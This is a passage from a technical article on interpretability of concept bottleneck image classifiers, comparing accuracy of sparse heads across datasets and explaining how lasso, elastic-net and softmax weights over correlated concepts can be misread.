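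Gating also changes how an explanation shows a concept's absence. In a Label-free CBM, a missing rosy breast can add to the score for a woodpecker. Behind a ReLU or JumpReLU gate, a low concept score becomes zero and contributes nothing. The head can still use the absence, but only through the class constant and because other classes don't get what the concept would have added to their scores. Neither effect appears in a list of the image's active concepts.

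## Measured accuracy as the head becomes sparser

Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that an ImageNet classifier loses little accuracy when most of the weights in its head are zero. Their network classified 74.03% of images correctly with a dense head over 2,048 unnamed features and 72.24% with a sparse one. About 20 features per class were enough for an accurate head. With sparse heads, a second ImageNet network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its images, lost 1.2 percentage points, and a classifier for ten kinds of scene lost 5.9. For comments that may contain insults, the sparse head was more accurate than the dense one, at 77.1% against 72.7%, probably because the dense head had overfitted.

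This result follows partly from the selection rule, which allows a loss of at most 5% in validation accuracy. The experiment therefore measured how few weights a classifier needs to stay within that margin. On ImageNet, the classifier needed about one feature in a hundred.

### From a dense head to about 30 weights per class

Oikarinen and colleagues added named concepts to the comparison. The table gives the percentage of test images that each of three heads classified correctly. Both sparse heads have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

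| Dataset | Classes | Dense head on raw features | Sparse head on raw features | Label-free CBM (sparse head on concept scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| Birds | 200 | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

On ImageNet, making the head sparse lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, and replacing raw features with concept scores lowers it by another 2.4. On CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10's but more classes, making the head sparse lowers accuracy by 11.8 points, and replacing raw features with concept scores then raises it by 6.8.

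The backbone is a better explanation for this than the number of classes, since ImageNet has the most classes and one of the smallest losses. The backbones for the birds and ImageNet had already learned the same classes, while the CIFAR pictures used CLIP and the scenes used an ImageNet network. A network that has learned a set of classes tends to have a few features that identify each one. In other networks, many features each carry a little of the evidence for a class, and a head with 30 weights can't use it all. Concept scores help because each one is a weighted sum of all the backbone's features, so 30 of them can draw on much more of the backbone than 30 raw features can.

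Results from Du and colleagues, who tested the birds and ImageNet with a large CLIP backbone, support this explanation. Making the head sparse lowered accuracy by 13.2 points on the birds and 11.2 on ImageNet, instead of 0.7 and 1.8. (Their description of this baseline is confusing, but its CIFAR figures with their other backbone are close to those of the sparse heads on raw features in the table.) Their own concept model, which averages 28 weights per class, scored only 4.7 and 3.5 points below the dense head.

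Raising the NEC from 30 to 50, then to 100, and finally using every available concept increased accuracy only slightly, with the clearest gain on Places365. If a concept model with all its concepts is barely more accurate than one with 30 per class, something other than sparsity causes most of its remaining gap to the dense head. The concept list may lack information that the raw features contain, or the model's ban on negative weights may lower accuracy.

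A similar number of weights also works when classes arrive in stages. In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) extended Label-free CBM to this setting and kept 35 to 55 nonzero weights per class. They trained it on the 200 bird species in ten stages, without storing images from earlier stages, and measured accuracy on all the species seen so far. Accuracy averaged 88.0% over the stages, against 88.7% for a version that could keep all the earlier images and 91.1% for the best method without concepts. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 85.6%, 87.8% and 92.8%. These gaps don't measure the effect of sparsity alone, because the methods without concepts differ in many other ways.

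The stages show how a class's weights depend on the other classes. In a chart of the weights for "tree swallow", the positive concepts remain as new species are added, but the head gains negative concepts that distinguish the swallow from the new species.

### From 30 weights to five

At an NEC of 5, concept models differ much more. Srivastava and colleagues compared four of them on the same CLIP backbone. Their published average covers six NEC levels from 5 to 30, so comparing it with the accuracy at 5 understates the drop. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5, followed by the average recalculated over the five levels from 10 to 30, both in percent.

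| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 84.1 / 85.7 | 56.5 / 63.4 | 31.4 / 57.0 | 52.9 / 64.1 |
| LaBo | 78.7 / 82.7 | 44.8 / 57.3 | 42.0 / 62.7 | 24.3 / 49.8 |
| LM4CV | 53.7 / 72.1 | 14.6 / 41.1 | 3.6 / 17.6 | 3.8 / 31.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 / 88.6 | 65.7 / 66.6 | 60.4 / 67.2 | 59.7 / 63.3 |

VLG-CBM is the most accurate model at an NEC of 5 on all four datasets, but on ImageNet, Label-free CBM is slightly more accurate at the higher NECs. VLG-CBM's higher published average on ImageNet, 62.70% against 62.24%, is due entirely to its result at an NEC of 5. This margin is too small to mean much without error bars, which Srivastava and colleagues don't report because repeating the experiments would have been too expensive.

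The two CIFAR datasets show the effect of the number of classes most clearly, because their pictures are similar and the backbone is of the same kind. Every model loses more accuracy with 100 classes than with 10, and the drop for Label-free CBM grows from 1.7 points to 6.9. The similarity of the classes also matters. Label-free CBM loses 26 points on 200 bird species and only 11 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which look nothing alike. Its list for the birds is also short, at about 210 concepts, so few of them can be specific to one species.

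LM4CV does so badly because all its classes share the same five concepts, so the model has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using only five numbers.

LaBo's CLIP scores come from a long list of phrases, many overlapping, such as "beautiful bird with a brightly colored body" and "beautiful bird with a brightly colored plumage". Any five of these scores probably contain little information, although the full set contains a lot. Label-free CBM has a milder version of the same problem, because its scores imitate CLIP's and are trained without class labels.

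VLG-CBM's curve is nearly flat because its detector checks each picture only for the concepts of that picture's class, so the concept labels reveal the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested how much this matters by having the detector look for every bird concept in every picture. At an NCC of about 1.5, the original version had come close to the 76.7% accuracy of the network without concepts, even with random words in place of the concepts. The changed version reached 69.1% at an NCC of 5, and its accuracy improved as the NCC limit rose, like that of the other models.

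The change may also have made the labels worse. In the new version, a picture with a concept's label scored higher for that concept than a picture without it only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a detector that makes many mistakes when it searches every picture for every concept. Even so, an accuracy of 75% with five weights per class is poor evidence that five named concepts are enough to recognise a bird, if the training labels already identified the bird.

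### Backbones and budgets

The backbone matters as much at an NEC of 5 as at 30. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with a backbone trained on the 200 species, and accuracy at an NEC of 5 rose from 60.4% to 75.8% for VLG-CBM and from 31.4% to 53.5% for Label-free CBM. On ImageNet, a backbone trained on its classes raised VLG-CBM from 59.7% to 73.2% and Label-free CBM from 52.9% to 60.3%. Most of these gains are as large as the differences between methods that papers report as progress, so accuracies measured with different backbones are not comparable.

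With the bird backbone, VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5 was less than one point below the original network's 76.7%. Srivastava and colleagues also tested both models on Waterbirds, which pastes the birds onto other backgrounds, and each got 69.83%. Building the sparse head on named bird parts therefore gave it no accuracy advantage over the dense head on the new backgrounds.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* introduced M-CBM in 2026, which takes its concepts from the backbone instead of asking a language model for a list. A sparse autoencoder breaks the backbone's features down into patterns, only a few of which are active for any one picture. GPT-4.1 names each pattern from example pictures, then labels up to about 1,000 pictures as showing that concept or not. A new layer learns to predict those labels, and GLM-SAGA fits the sparse head on top.

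The paper compared models at the same NCC, with 95% coverage. DN-CBM, also in the comparison, finds its concepts with a sparse autoencoder too, but it works only with CLIP and skips the labelling step. The skin lesions are divided into seven classes. As before, the first number is the accuracy at level 5 and the second is the recalculated average for levels 10 to 30.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
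|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1 / 73.7 | 61.4 / 68.8 | 62.2 / 70.5 |
| DN-CBM (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 48.1 / 69.8 | 43.9 / 58.5 | 60.2 / 71.9 |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every picture | 69.1 / 72.9 | 64.6 / 74.2 | not run |
| M-CBM | 73.7 / 74.3 | 72.8 / 76.1 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

The missing entry would have taken about 300 days on one graphics card. M-CBM has the best result in every column, but its lead depends heavily on the budget. On the bird data, it beats Label-free CBM by almost 16 points at an NCC of 5 and by only 0.6 points at the higher levels. Accuracy is therefore a strong reason to prefer M-CBM for explanations with five concepts, but hardly a reason for explanations with 20.

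Limiting weights instead of contributions lowers M-CBM's accuracy a little. At an NEC of 5 it gets 72.5% on the birds and 71.2% on ImageNet, both about one point lower than at an NCC of 5. On the skin lesions the difference is 3.4 points, which fits the objection that NEC is too strict when there are few classes.

### Better scores matter most in sparse heads

The same paper repeated the M-CBM experiments with an openly available model, InternVL3.5, in place of GPT-4.1. InternVL3.5 gave the concepts vaguer names, so more of them merged as duplicates, leaving 1,768 concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648. The concept layer also reproduced the labels less well. The chance that it scored a picture with a given label above one without it fell from 89% to 71%.

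At an NCC of 5, ImageNet accuracy fell 15.4 points, from 72.2% to 56.8%. Averaged over the levels from 10 to 30, it fell by less than 3 points. On the bird dataset, the cheaper labels lowered accuracy by 2.3 points at an NCC of 5, but not at the higher levels, where it was 74.5% with the cheaper labels and 74.3% without them.

So additional weights can largely make up for worse scores. This may be because averaging many noisy measurements of real concepts gives a good measurement. It may also be because the scores leak information about the class, and a head with more weights can use more of it. The paper favors the leakage explanation for the birds and the skin lesions, where separating the classes may take less information than on ImageNet, but accuracy alone can't settle which explanation is right. A good result at 30 weights per class is therefore weak evidence that the concept scores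 are good, and one at five is stronger evidence, provided that the labels haven't revealed the class.

### Cutting down a finished head

The heads described so far were made sparse during fitting, apart from a small final trim in some cases. Many explanations instead take a head as it is and show only its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested how much such a list leaves out by keeping only the k features with the largest weights, then by removing only those k. Their sentence classifier, described earlier, lost almost all its predictive ability when they kept only its top five features. The table gives their results for other tasks, in percent.

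| Task | k | Dense: all | Dense: top k | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top k | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, robust network | 10 | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Ten scene classes | 10 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
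| Obscene comments | 5 | 80.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 72.4 | 50.0 |

The "top k" columns show whether the listed features are sufficient, and the "rest" columns show whether they are necessary. In the sparse heads, the features are usually both. On the ten scene classes, for example, removing the top ten features reduces the sparse head's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

The dense head for the same scenes, by contrast, reaches its full accuracy with only its top ten features, and nearly the same accuracy with only the others. The network contains the same information several times over. A list of the head's ten largest weights would therefore describe one adequate way of recognising a scene, but the classifier does not depend on those ten features.

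A list of the top ten features can omit a good part of how even a sparse head works. In the robust ImageNet network, the top ten features give 45.8% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the full sparse head.

Concept models have the same problem. When Srivastava and colleagues cut the models to five weights per bird class, as described earlier, the cut changed between 49% and 98% of the decisions of the three models they had not fitted for that budget. The highest figure, for LM4CV, is close to the 99.5% expected from random guessing among 200 species. VLG-CBM's figure was only 0.12%, but a low figure was almost guaranteed because the model had been fitted for that budget. A fair test would have cut down a version with 30 weights per class.

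Du and colleagues tested a looser limit by replacing sparsemax, which their model uses during training, with a hard selection of the 30 strongest concepts. With the CLIP backbone, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 65.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.6% to 75.2% on ImageNet. It barely changed on CIFAR-10 (97.3% against 97.2%), and with the smaller backbone it rose slightly on Places365. The CIFAR-10 result isn't surprising, because 30 concepts are a large share of that dataset's short list, but the pattern across the other datasets is hard to explain.

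The hard cut reduced accuracy more when the models used a new concept list. On ImageNet, with concepts from another language model, the model with sparsemax classified 51.7% of images correctly, and the version with the hard cut classified 15.1% correctly.

Refitting a head for a smaller budget avoids this damage, but it can change the explanation. Srivastava and colleagues list the largest contributions for a few bird photographs from Label-free CBM, at its usual sparsity and at an NEC of 5. For one bird, "white breast with brown spots" made the second-largest contribution at the usual sparsity, 1.93. In the sparser head it contributed 0.08 at most, while the top concept, the absence of dark wingtips, only fell from 2.07 to 1.80. For another bird, the contribution of "iridescent feathers" fell from 1.37 to 0.27, while that of the absence of a black bib barely changed. These are only two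 photographs, but a person reading the first list would have named the spotted breast as a main reason for the decision, and the sparser head barely uses it.

### Concepts used across all classes

With many classes, a limit of five weights per class hardly restricts the total number of concepts in use, as M-CBM's heads at an NEC of 5 show. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected number of concepts in use if five concepts were picked at random for each of C classes from a list of K, which is K(1 − (1 − 5/K)^C).

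| Dataset | Classes | Concepts on the list | Nonzero weights | Concepts used | Expected if picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 73 | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Birds | 200 | 278 | 1,000 | 253 | 271 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,648 | 5,000 | 2,343 | 2,248 |

The total number of concepts the fitted heads use is close to what random selection would give, although the heads don't select at random. The total therefore mostly reflects the number of classes and the length of the concept list. For the birds and ImageNet, roughly nine in ten concepts have a nonzero weight for at least one class. Switching to an NCC of 5 raises the number of concepts used from 29 to 47 for the skin lesions, but only from 253 to 271 for the birds.

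This arithmetic also explains why Schrodi and colleagues still counted thousands of active concepts per ImageNet picture in VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5. Each class has its own short list of concepts, and together the lists cover most of the concepts.

A reader can read the weights of one class in a minute, but checking that every score in the ImageNet head measures the concept it is named for would mean examining 2,343 concepts, each of which affects about two classes on average. The bird head has only 253 concepts, but each has a weight for about four species, so a single misleading score can distort the explanations of several species.

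## The mathematics of weights over correlated concepts

A head's weights can mislead even when every score measures exactly the concept it is named after, because the weights also depend on how the scores vary together. For example, suppose a head with a single output predicts the label "bird" from scores for "wings" and "feathers", and the scores and the label are all standardised. In an invented set of photographs, the correlation with the label is 0.60 for "wings" and 0.55 for "feathers", and the correlation between the two scores is 0.95.

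A squared-error fit needs nothing else from the data. With w₁ for the weight of "wings" and w₂ for that of "feathers", half the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+w_1^2+w_2^2+2(0.95)\,w_1w_2-2(0.60)\,w_1-2(0.55)\,w_2\big)$$

### Three heads from the same correlations

Without a penalty, the best weights make both derivatives zero:

$$w_1+0.95\,w_2=0.60,\qquad 0.95\,w_1+w_2=0.55$$

Substituting the first equation into the second leaves 0.0975 w₂ = −0.02, so w₂ is about −0.21 and w₁ about 0.79.

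A reader of this head would probably conclude that feathers are evidence against a bird. In the data, photographs with high "feathers" scores show birds far more often than the rest do. The negative weight concerns only what "feathers" adds to "wings". If it added nothing, its correlation with the label would be 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The actual figure is 0.55, so among photographs with the same "wings" score, those with more feathers are slightly less likely to show birds. (Some of them may show pillows.)

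The weight on "feathers" is therefore a correct answer to the data question, but it describes only the small amount that "feathers" adds to "wings". "Wings" alone explains 36.0% of the variance in the label, and both concepts together explain 36.4%. The weight is also hard to estimate, because "wings" accounts for about 90% of the variance in "feathers". With 100 photographs, its standard error would be about 0.26, and it would be positive in roughly one sample in five.

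With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.05 and a weight of zero on "feathers", the soft threshold gives "wings" a weight of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The covariance of "feathers" with the remaining error is then 0.55 − 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.0275. This is below 0.05, so its weight stays at zero. "Feathers" would have got a weight of 0.50 if "wings" had not been on the list, so the zero doesn't mean that feathers have nothing to do with birds. Relaxing the penalty doesn't reveal the connection either, because "feathers" stays at zero until λ falls to about 0.01 and then enters with a negative weight.

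An L2 penalty of 1 adds half the sum of squared weights to the error, which changes the equations to

$$2w_1+0.95\,w_2=0.60,\qquad 0.95\,w_1+2w_2=0.55$$

The solution gives weights of about 0.22 and 0.17. They represent nearly the same piece of evidence, which is fairly strong, but a reader would take them for two separate, rather weak pieces of similar strength.

| Head | Weight for "wings" | Weight for "feathers" | Correlation of output with label | Tempting but wrong conclusion |
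|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.603 | Feathers are evidence against a bird |
| L1, λ = 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.600 | Feathers are unrelated to birds |
| L2 penalty of 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.585 | Wings and feathers are separate, weak clues |

The three heads rank photographs almost equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one set of weights. The model question still has an exact answer for each set. If the "feathers" score rises by one standard deviation while "wings" stays fixed, the output changes by −0.21, 0 or 0.17, depending on the head. But such a change hardly ever happens in these photographs, because the standard deviation of "feathers" once "wings" is fixed is only 0.31, less than a third of that rise.

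### Duplicates and the grouping effect

Subtracting one equation from the other shows where the instability comes from. With r₁ and r₂ for the correlations with the label, ρ for the correlation between the scores and μ for the strength of the L2 penalty,

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{r_1-r_2}{1-\rho+\mu}$$

Without a penalty, a difference of 0.05 between the correlations becomes a difference of 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 between the weights. With μ = 1 it becomes 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.05. An L1 penalty doesn't change the formula if both weights are nonzero and have the same sign, because it subtracts the same amount from both equations.

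The sum of the two weights changes much less than their difference. It is 0.59 without a penalty and 0.55 with the L1 penalty, so a reader who treats "wings or feathers" as one concept gets nearly the same weight from both heads.

For exact duplicates, ρ is 1 and the formula without an L2 penalty breaks down. Suppose two differently worded concepts have identical scores, each with a correlation of 0.60 with the label. An L1 penalty of 0.05 fixes the sum of their weights at 0.55, but any split without a negative weight, such as 0.55 and 0 or 0.30 and 0.25, gives the same predictions and the same penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005) proved this in general in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They also proved that a strictly convex penalty, such as the elastic net with any L2 part, gives duplicates equal weights. At α = 0.99, each concept would get a weight of about 0.275.

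Equal weights have a drawback too, because each one shrinks as the list includes more names for the same thing. With an L2 penalty of 1, a single concept with a correlation of 0.60 gets a weight of 0.30. Two copies get 0.20 each, and three get 0.15. An unrelated concept with a correlation of 0.50 would get 0.25, outranking each of the copies. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, describe k identical predictors as each getting one k-th of the weight a single one would get, which is close to exact when the penalty is weak. So if a language model writes five phrases for a bird's beak and one for its tail, the beak can look less important than it is.

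Near-duplicates are more common than exact ones. For these, Zou and Hastie proved that the elastic net has a grouping effect, meaning that it gives highly correlated predictors similar weights. In the notation used here, with a standardised target and two weights of the same sign, their bound becomes

$$|w_1-w_2|\le\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

(Their own α is defined the other way round, with 0 for the lasso.) For "wings" and "feathers" the numerator is 0.316, so an L2 penalty of 1 keeps the weights within 0.316 of each other. The actual difference is 0.05. With λ = 0.05 and α = 0.99, the L2 part has a strength of only 0.0005, and the bound is 632, which is too loose to be useful. A bound of 0.1 at those settings would require the correlation between the scores to be within about a billionth of 1.

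The exact formula shows, as the loose bound can't, that the grouping has gone at α = 0.99. The divisor rises only from 0.05 to 0.0505, which shrinks the difference between the weights by about 1%. In this example, the elastic net returns the same weights as pure L1, 0.55 and 0. With λ still at 0.05, α would have to fall to about 0.23 before "feathers" got any weight. Friedman and colleagues state that the elastic net with α just below 1 behaves much like the lasso, but without the wild behaviour that extreme correlations cause. To show the elastic net averaging correlated genes in data from 72 leukaemia patients, they set α to 0.2. The elastic net's tendency to keep correlated variables together therefore hardly applies to concept heads fitted at α = 0.99.

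A head with a larger L2 part in its penalty would group correlated concepts by giving them similar weights, but this wouldn't show that each concept in a group matters. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* notes that elastic-net groupings come from the pattern of exposures, not from their association with the outcome. Similarly, if a concept head gives "wings" and "feathers" similar weights, this is mainly evidence that the two scores rise and fall together. The data question has a reasonable answer for the group, but not for each concept in it.

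### When L1 selects the right concepts

With unlimited data, one might hope that L1 would at least settle on the right concepts. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when it does. They assume that the target really is a weighted sum of a few variables plus noise, and count a fit as correct only if it has zeros in the right places and the right sign everywhere else. The answer depends on what they call the irrepresentable condition:

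$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_1)\,\big|<1$$

Here $\beta_1$ contains the true nonzero weights, $C_{11}$ the correlations among the relevant variables, and $C_{21}$ the correlations between the irrelevant variables and the relevant ones. For each irrelevant variable, the inequality restricts the coefficients of the least-squares regression that predicts it from the relevant variables. The sum of these coefficients, after reversing the sign of any whose variable has a negative true weight, must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu show that, apart from a technicality about how close to −1 or 1 the sum may come, the condition is necessary and sufficient when the number of variables is fixed.

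With only two concepts, the condition always holds unless they are exact duplicates. If only "wings" mattered, the total for "feathers" would be 0.95, and with enough photographs and a suitable λ, L1 would correctly set the weight on "feathers" to zero. Near-duplication alone therefore doesn't prevent L1 from selecting the right concept, although a total so close to 1 makes the selection harder with limited data.

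The lasso can select an irrelevant concept even when there are only three to choose from. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 observations of two independent variables and a third equal to two-thirds of the first plus two-thirds of the second, plus a little independent noise. The target was 2 times the first variable plus 3 times the second, plus noise, so the third was irrelevant once the other two were known. The relevant variables might be the concepts "long legs" and "long neck", and the third "looks like a wading bird". The total for the third variable is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which exceeds 1, so the condition fails. The lasso gave the third variable a weight before either of the others and never removed it.

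More data doesn't help because, even with unlimited data and a small λ, the three weights are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ. At λ = 0.1 they are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, and the third reaches zero only when λ does. One unit of weight on the umbrella concept can replace two-thirds of a unit on each of the other two. This swap cuts the total weight from 4/3 to 1, so it reduces the L1 penalty however small λ is. When Zhao and Yu changed the first true weight from 2 to −2, the two parts of the total cancelled to 0, the condition held, and the lasso could drop the third variable.

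Concept lists often contain such umbrella concepts, and Label-free CBM includes them by design. The problem is hard to notice because the resulting weights would look sensible to a reader.

To gauge how demanding the condition is, Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several sizes and counted how many met it. With 8 variables, of which 1 was relevant, all of them did. With 32 variables and 4 relevant ones, 83.1% did, and with 256 variables and 32 relevant ones, 19.5%. With 256 variables and 64 relevant ones, none did. Label-free CBM's bird head is closest in its proportions to the case with 256 variables and 32 relevant ones, though the comparison is rough because correlations between concept scores aren't random. The condition can hold even when correlations are strong, as it does whenever every pair of variables has the same positive correlation below 1. Problems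 arise when the relevant concepts can jointly predict an irrelevant one well.

Zhao and Yu checked the theory at a realistic sample size in a second simulation, with 100 observations of 32 variables, five of them relevant. They counted a run as a success if any point on the regularisation path had the right zeros and signs, so a better choice of λ would not have fixed a failed run. Nearly every run succeeded when the condition held comfortably, and hardly any did when it clearly failed.

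Nobody can check the condition for a real concept head, because it depends on which concepts truly matter, which is what the head was supposed to reveal. There may also be no true sparse model to recover. A nonzero weight under L1 still answers the model question. For the data question, it shows only that using the concept reduced the error enough to offset the penalty on its weight, and most readers infer more than that. Resampling can expose selections that vary from one sample to the next, but it would not flag an umbrella concept that L1 picks every time.

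### Suppressors

A concept can also get a large weight even if it is unrelated to the class. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two channels of a brain recording, where one picks up a signal plus the heartbeat and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The same arithmetic applies to concept scores. Suppose the score for "stripes" is a picture's true stripiness plus its brightness, because the scoring step confuses the two. A second score, "bright photo", measures only brightness, which is unrelated to stripiness. Subtracting the second score from the first recovers stripiness exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1.

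In a head for "zebra", "bright photo" is a suppressor, and its weight of −1 removes an error from another score. A reader would wrongly take the −1 to mean that zebras appear in dark photographs.

An L1 penalty doesn't reliably remove suppressors. If stripiness and brightness have the same variance, the weights on standardised scores are about 1.41 and −1.00. A penalty of λ = 0.05 shrinks them to 1.24 and −0.83, and the suppressor's weight reaches zero only when λ is about 0.29. Haufe and colleagues note more generally that sparse weights may extract a signal present in many channels, and dense weights may extract one present in a single channel.

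In another of their examples, a channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one, and both weights are positive. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the best combination of the two channels raises this to 0.92. But the ratio of the weights depends on the units. The uninformative channel varies much less, and after standardisation its weight is only 0.43 times the other. With two standardised scores and no penalty, the size of a pure suppressor's weight always equals the size of the other weight multiplied by the absolute correlation between the scores, so it can never be larger.

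This protection disappears with more scores. Suppose there are five scores, each the sum of stripiness, brightness and independent noise, with all three components of equal variance, and a sixth score for brightness alone. After standardisation, the best weights are about 0.29 for each of the five and −0.83 for brightness. Brightness, the suppressor, now has the largest weight in absolute value because it corrects five scores at once. Concept scores computed from the same image features could easily share an error like this.

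It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In semi-simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, features without signal did not always get a misleading weight, and a high weight was unlikely in most cases. The weights depended on how noisy the signal was and how many channels carried it. A suppressor is therefore a possible explanation for a strange weight, but it shouldn't be the default explanation.

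The suppressor's weight is also a correct answer to both the model question and the data question. Raising the "bright photo" score alone does lower the output, and brightness does help to predict stripiness once the "stripes" score is known. But readers would be wrong to conclude that brightness is related to the class just because it helps the prediction.

Changing the photograph is a different test from changing one score. Brightening the photograph raises both scores by the same amount, and the output doesn't change because the changes in the two terms cancel. The weight of −1 describes only one of those terms.

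Wong and colleagues examined a language model that its developers had trained not to treat words for religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of a toxic comment. In the sparse head, such words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted towards "not toxic". The weights alone could not rule out harmless suppression, in which one feature cancels an error in others. Wong and colleagues then appended the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly rated as toxic. In the three examples they print, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the threshold for calling a comment toxic. The net effect was not zero, so the model did treat the word as evidence against toxicity. Three comments close to the threshold don't show how large the effect usually is.

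### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a way to turn weights into numbers that show where a signal is present. Let W be the matrix of weights, with one column per output, $\Sigma_x$ the covariance matrix of the scores and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ the covariance matrix of the outputs. The activation patterns are the columns of

$$A=\Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

For a single output, the pattern is each score's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the first brightness example, the output is pure stripiness. If its variance is 1, the raw "stripes" score has a covariance of 1 with it, and "bright photo" has a covariance of 0. The weights of 1 and −1 therefore become a pattern of 1 and 0, with the 0 belonging to the suppressor, "bright photo".

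For "wings" and "feathers", the three heads' patterns agree much better than their weights do. When the pattern value for "wings" is scaled to 1, the value for "feathers" is 0.92 in the head without a penalty, 0.95 in the L1 head and 0.99 in the L2 head. In all three patterns, both scores rise with the output.

The formula assumes that each concept score is a weighted sum of the extracted signals plus noise. The noise must be uncorrelated with those signals, and no signal may be a linear combination of the others. The first requirement adds no restriction, because Haufe and colleagues prove that exactly one such description exists for any linear head that meets the second. The second can fail in a concept head. With two classes, the elastic net gives each concept equal and opposite weights, so one class score is the negative of the other apart from a constant, and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ has no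 inverse. The single-output version of the formula still works for each class separately.

A more serious limit is that a pattern is only as good as the head it comes from. If the output still contains some brightness, "bright photo" will also appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

Haufe and colleagues tested the idea on simulated recordings with 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distracting source 60% and noise 30%. Over 100 datasets, the correlation between the signal's true pattern and a classifier's weights was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. For the activation patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. They conclude that regularisation doesn't make weights easier to interpret. Judging by their figures, it seems to help somewhat, but every set of weights remained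 large in a corner of the grid that held only the distracting source. Those false weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test.

This simulation favoured the patterns, because it generated the data from the kind of sum that the formula assumes. The assumption has a physical basis for electrical recordings from the scalp, because currents from different parts of the brain add up at each electrode. In one person's resting recording, a single brain source accounted almost perfectly for each of five patterns (correlations of at least 0.96) but poorly for the corresponding weights (at most 0.56). Concept scores come from a neural network, and no comparable physics guarantees that signals add up in them.

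Patterns also can't separate correlated causes, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. "Feathers" gets 0.92 although it adds almost nothing to "wings", and "dining table" would get a high value for "wine glass" if the two often appear together. For a least-squares head, the pattern is proportional to each score's covariance with the label, which anyone can calculate without fitting a head. For penalised or softmax heads, this holds only approximately. A pattern therefore shows which scores are associated with the class, whereas the data question is what a concept adds when the others are known. It makes sense to print the weight and the pattern value side by side, since a concept with a large weight and a pattern value near zero is probably a suppressor. Neither number establishes a cause. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues,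 2015) proposes rules for that separate problem.

### What a zero means in a softmax head

When the head has several classes instead of one output, the weights are ambiguous even if the concept scores are perfectly uncorrelated. Adding the same number c to a concept's weight in every class changes every class score by cz for any image that scores z on that concept. The differences between class scores stay the same, so the softmax probabilities do too.

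The data therefore can't determine where zero lies, and the penalty decides it. As Friedman and colleagues point out, a fitted head must use the shift with the smallest penalty, and each concept's shift can be found separately. If $\beta_k$ is the concept's weight for class k, the best amount t to subtract minimises

$$\sum_{k}\Big[\tfrac12(1-\alpha)(\beta_k-t)^2+\alpha\,|\beta_k-t|\Big]$$

With pure L2, the best t is the mean of the weights. With pure L1, the best t is their median, because only the sum of absolute distances between t and the weights remains. Raising t slightly brings it closer to every weight above it and further from every weight below it, so the sum stops falling when as many weights lie above t as below.

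The table shows invented weights for "feathers" in a head with five classes. All three columns give identical predictions.

| Class | Original weights | Shifted by the median (pure L1) | Shifted by the mean (pure L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| sparrow | 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 |
| owl | 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 |
| cat | 0 | −0.9 | −0.56 |
| car | 0 | −0.9 | −0.56 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.24 |

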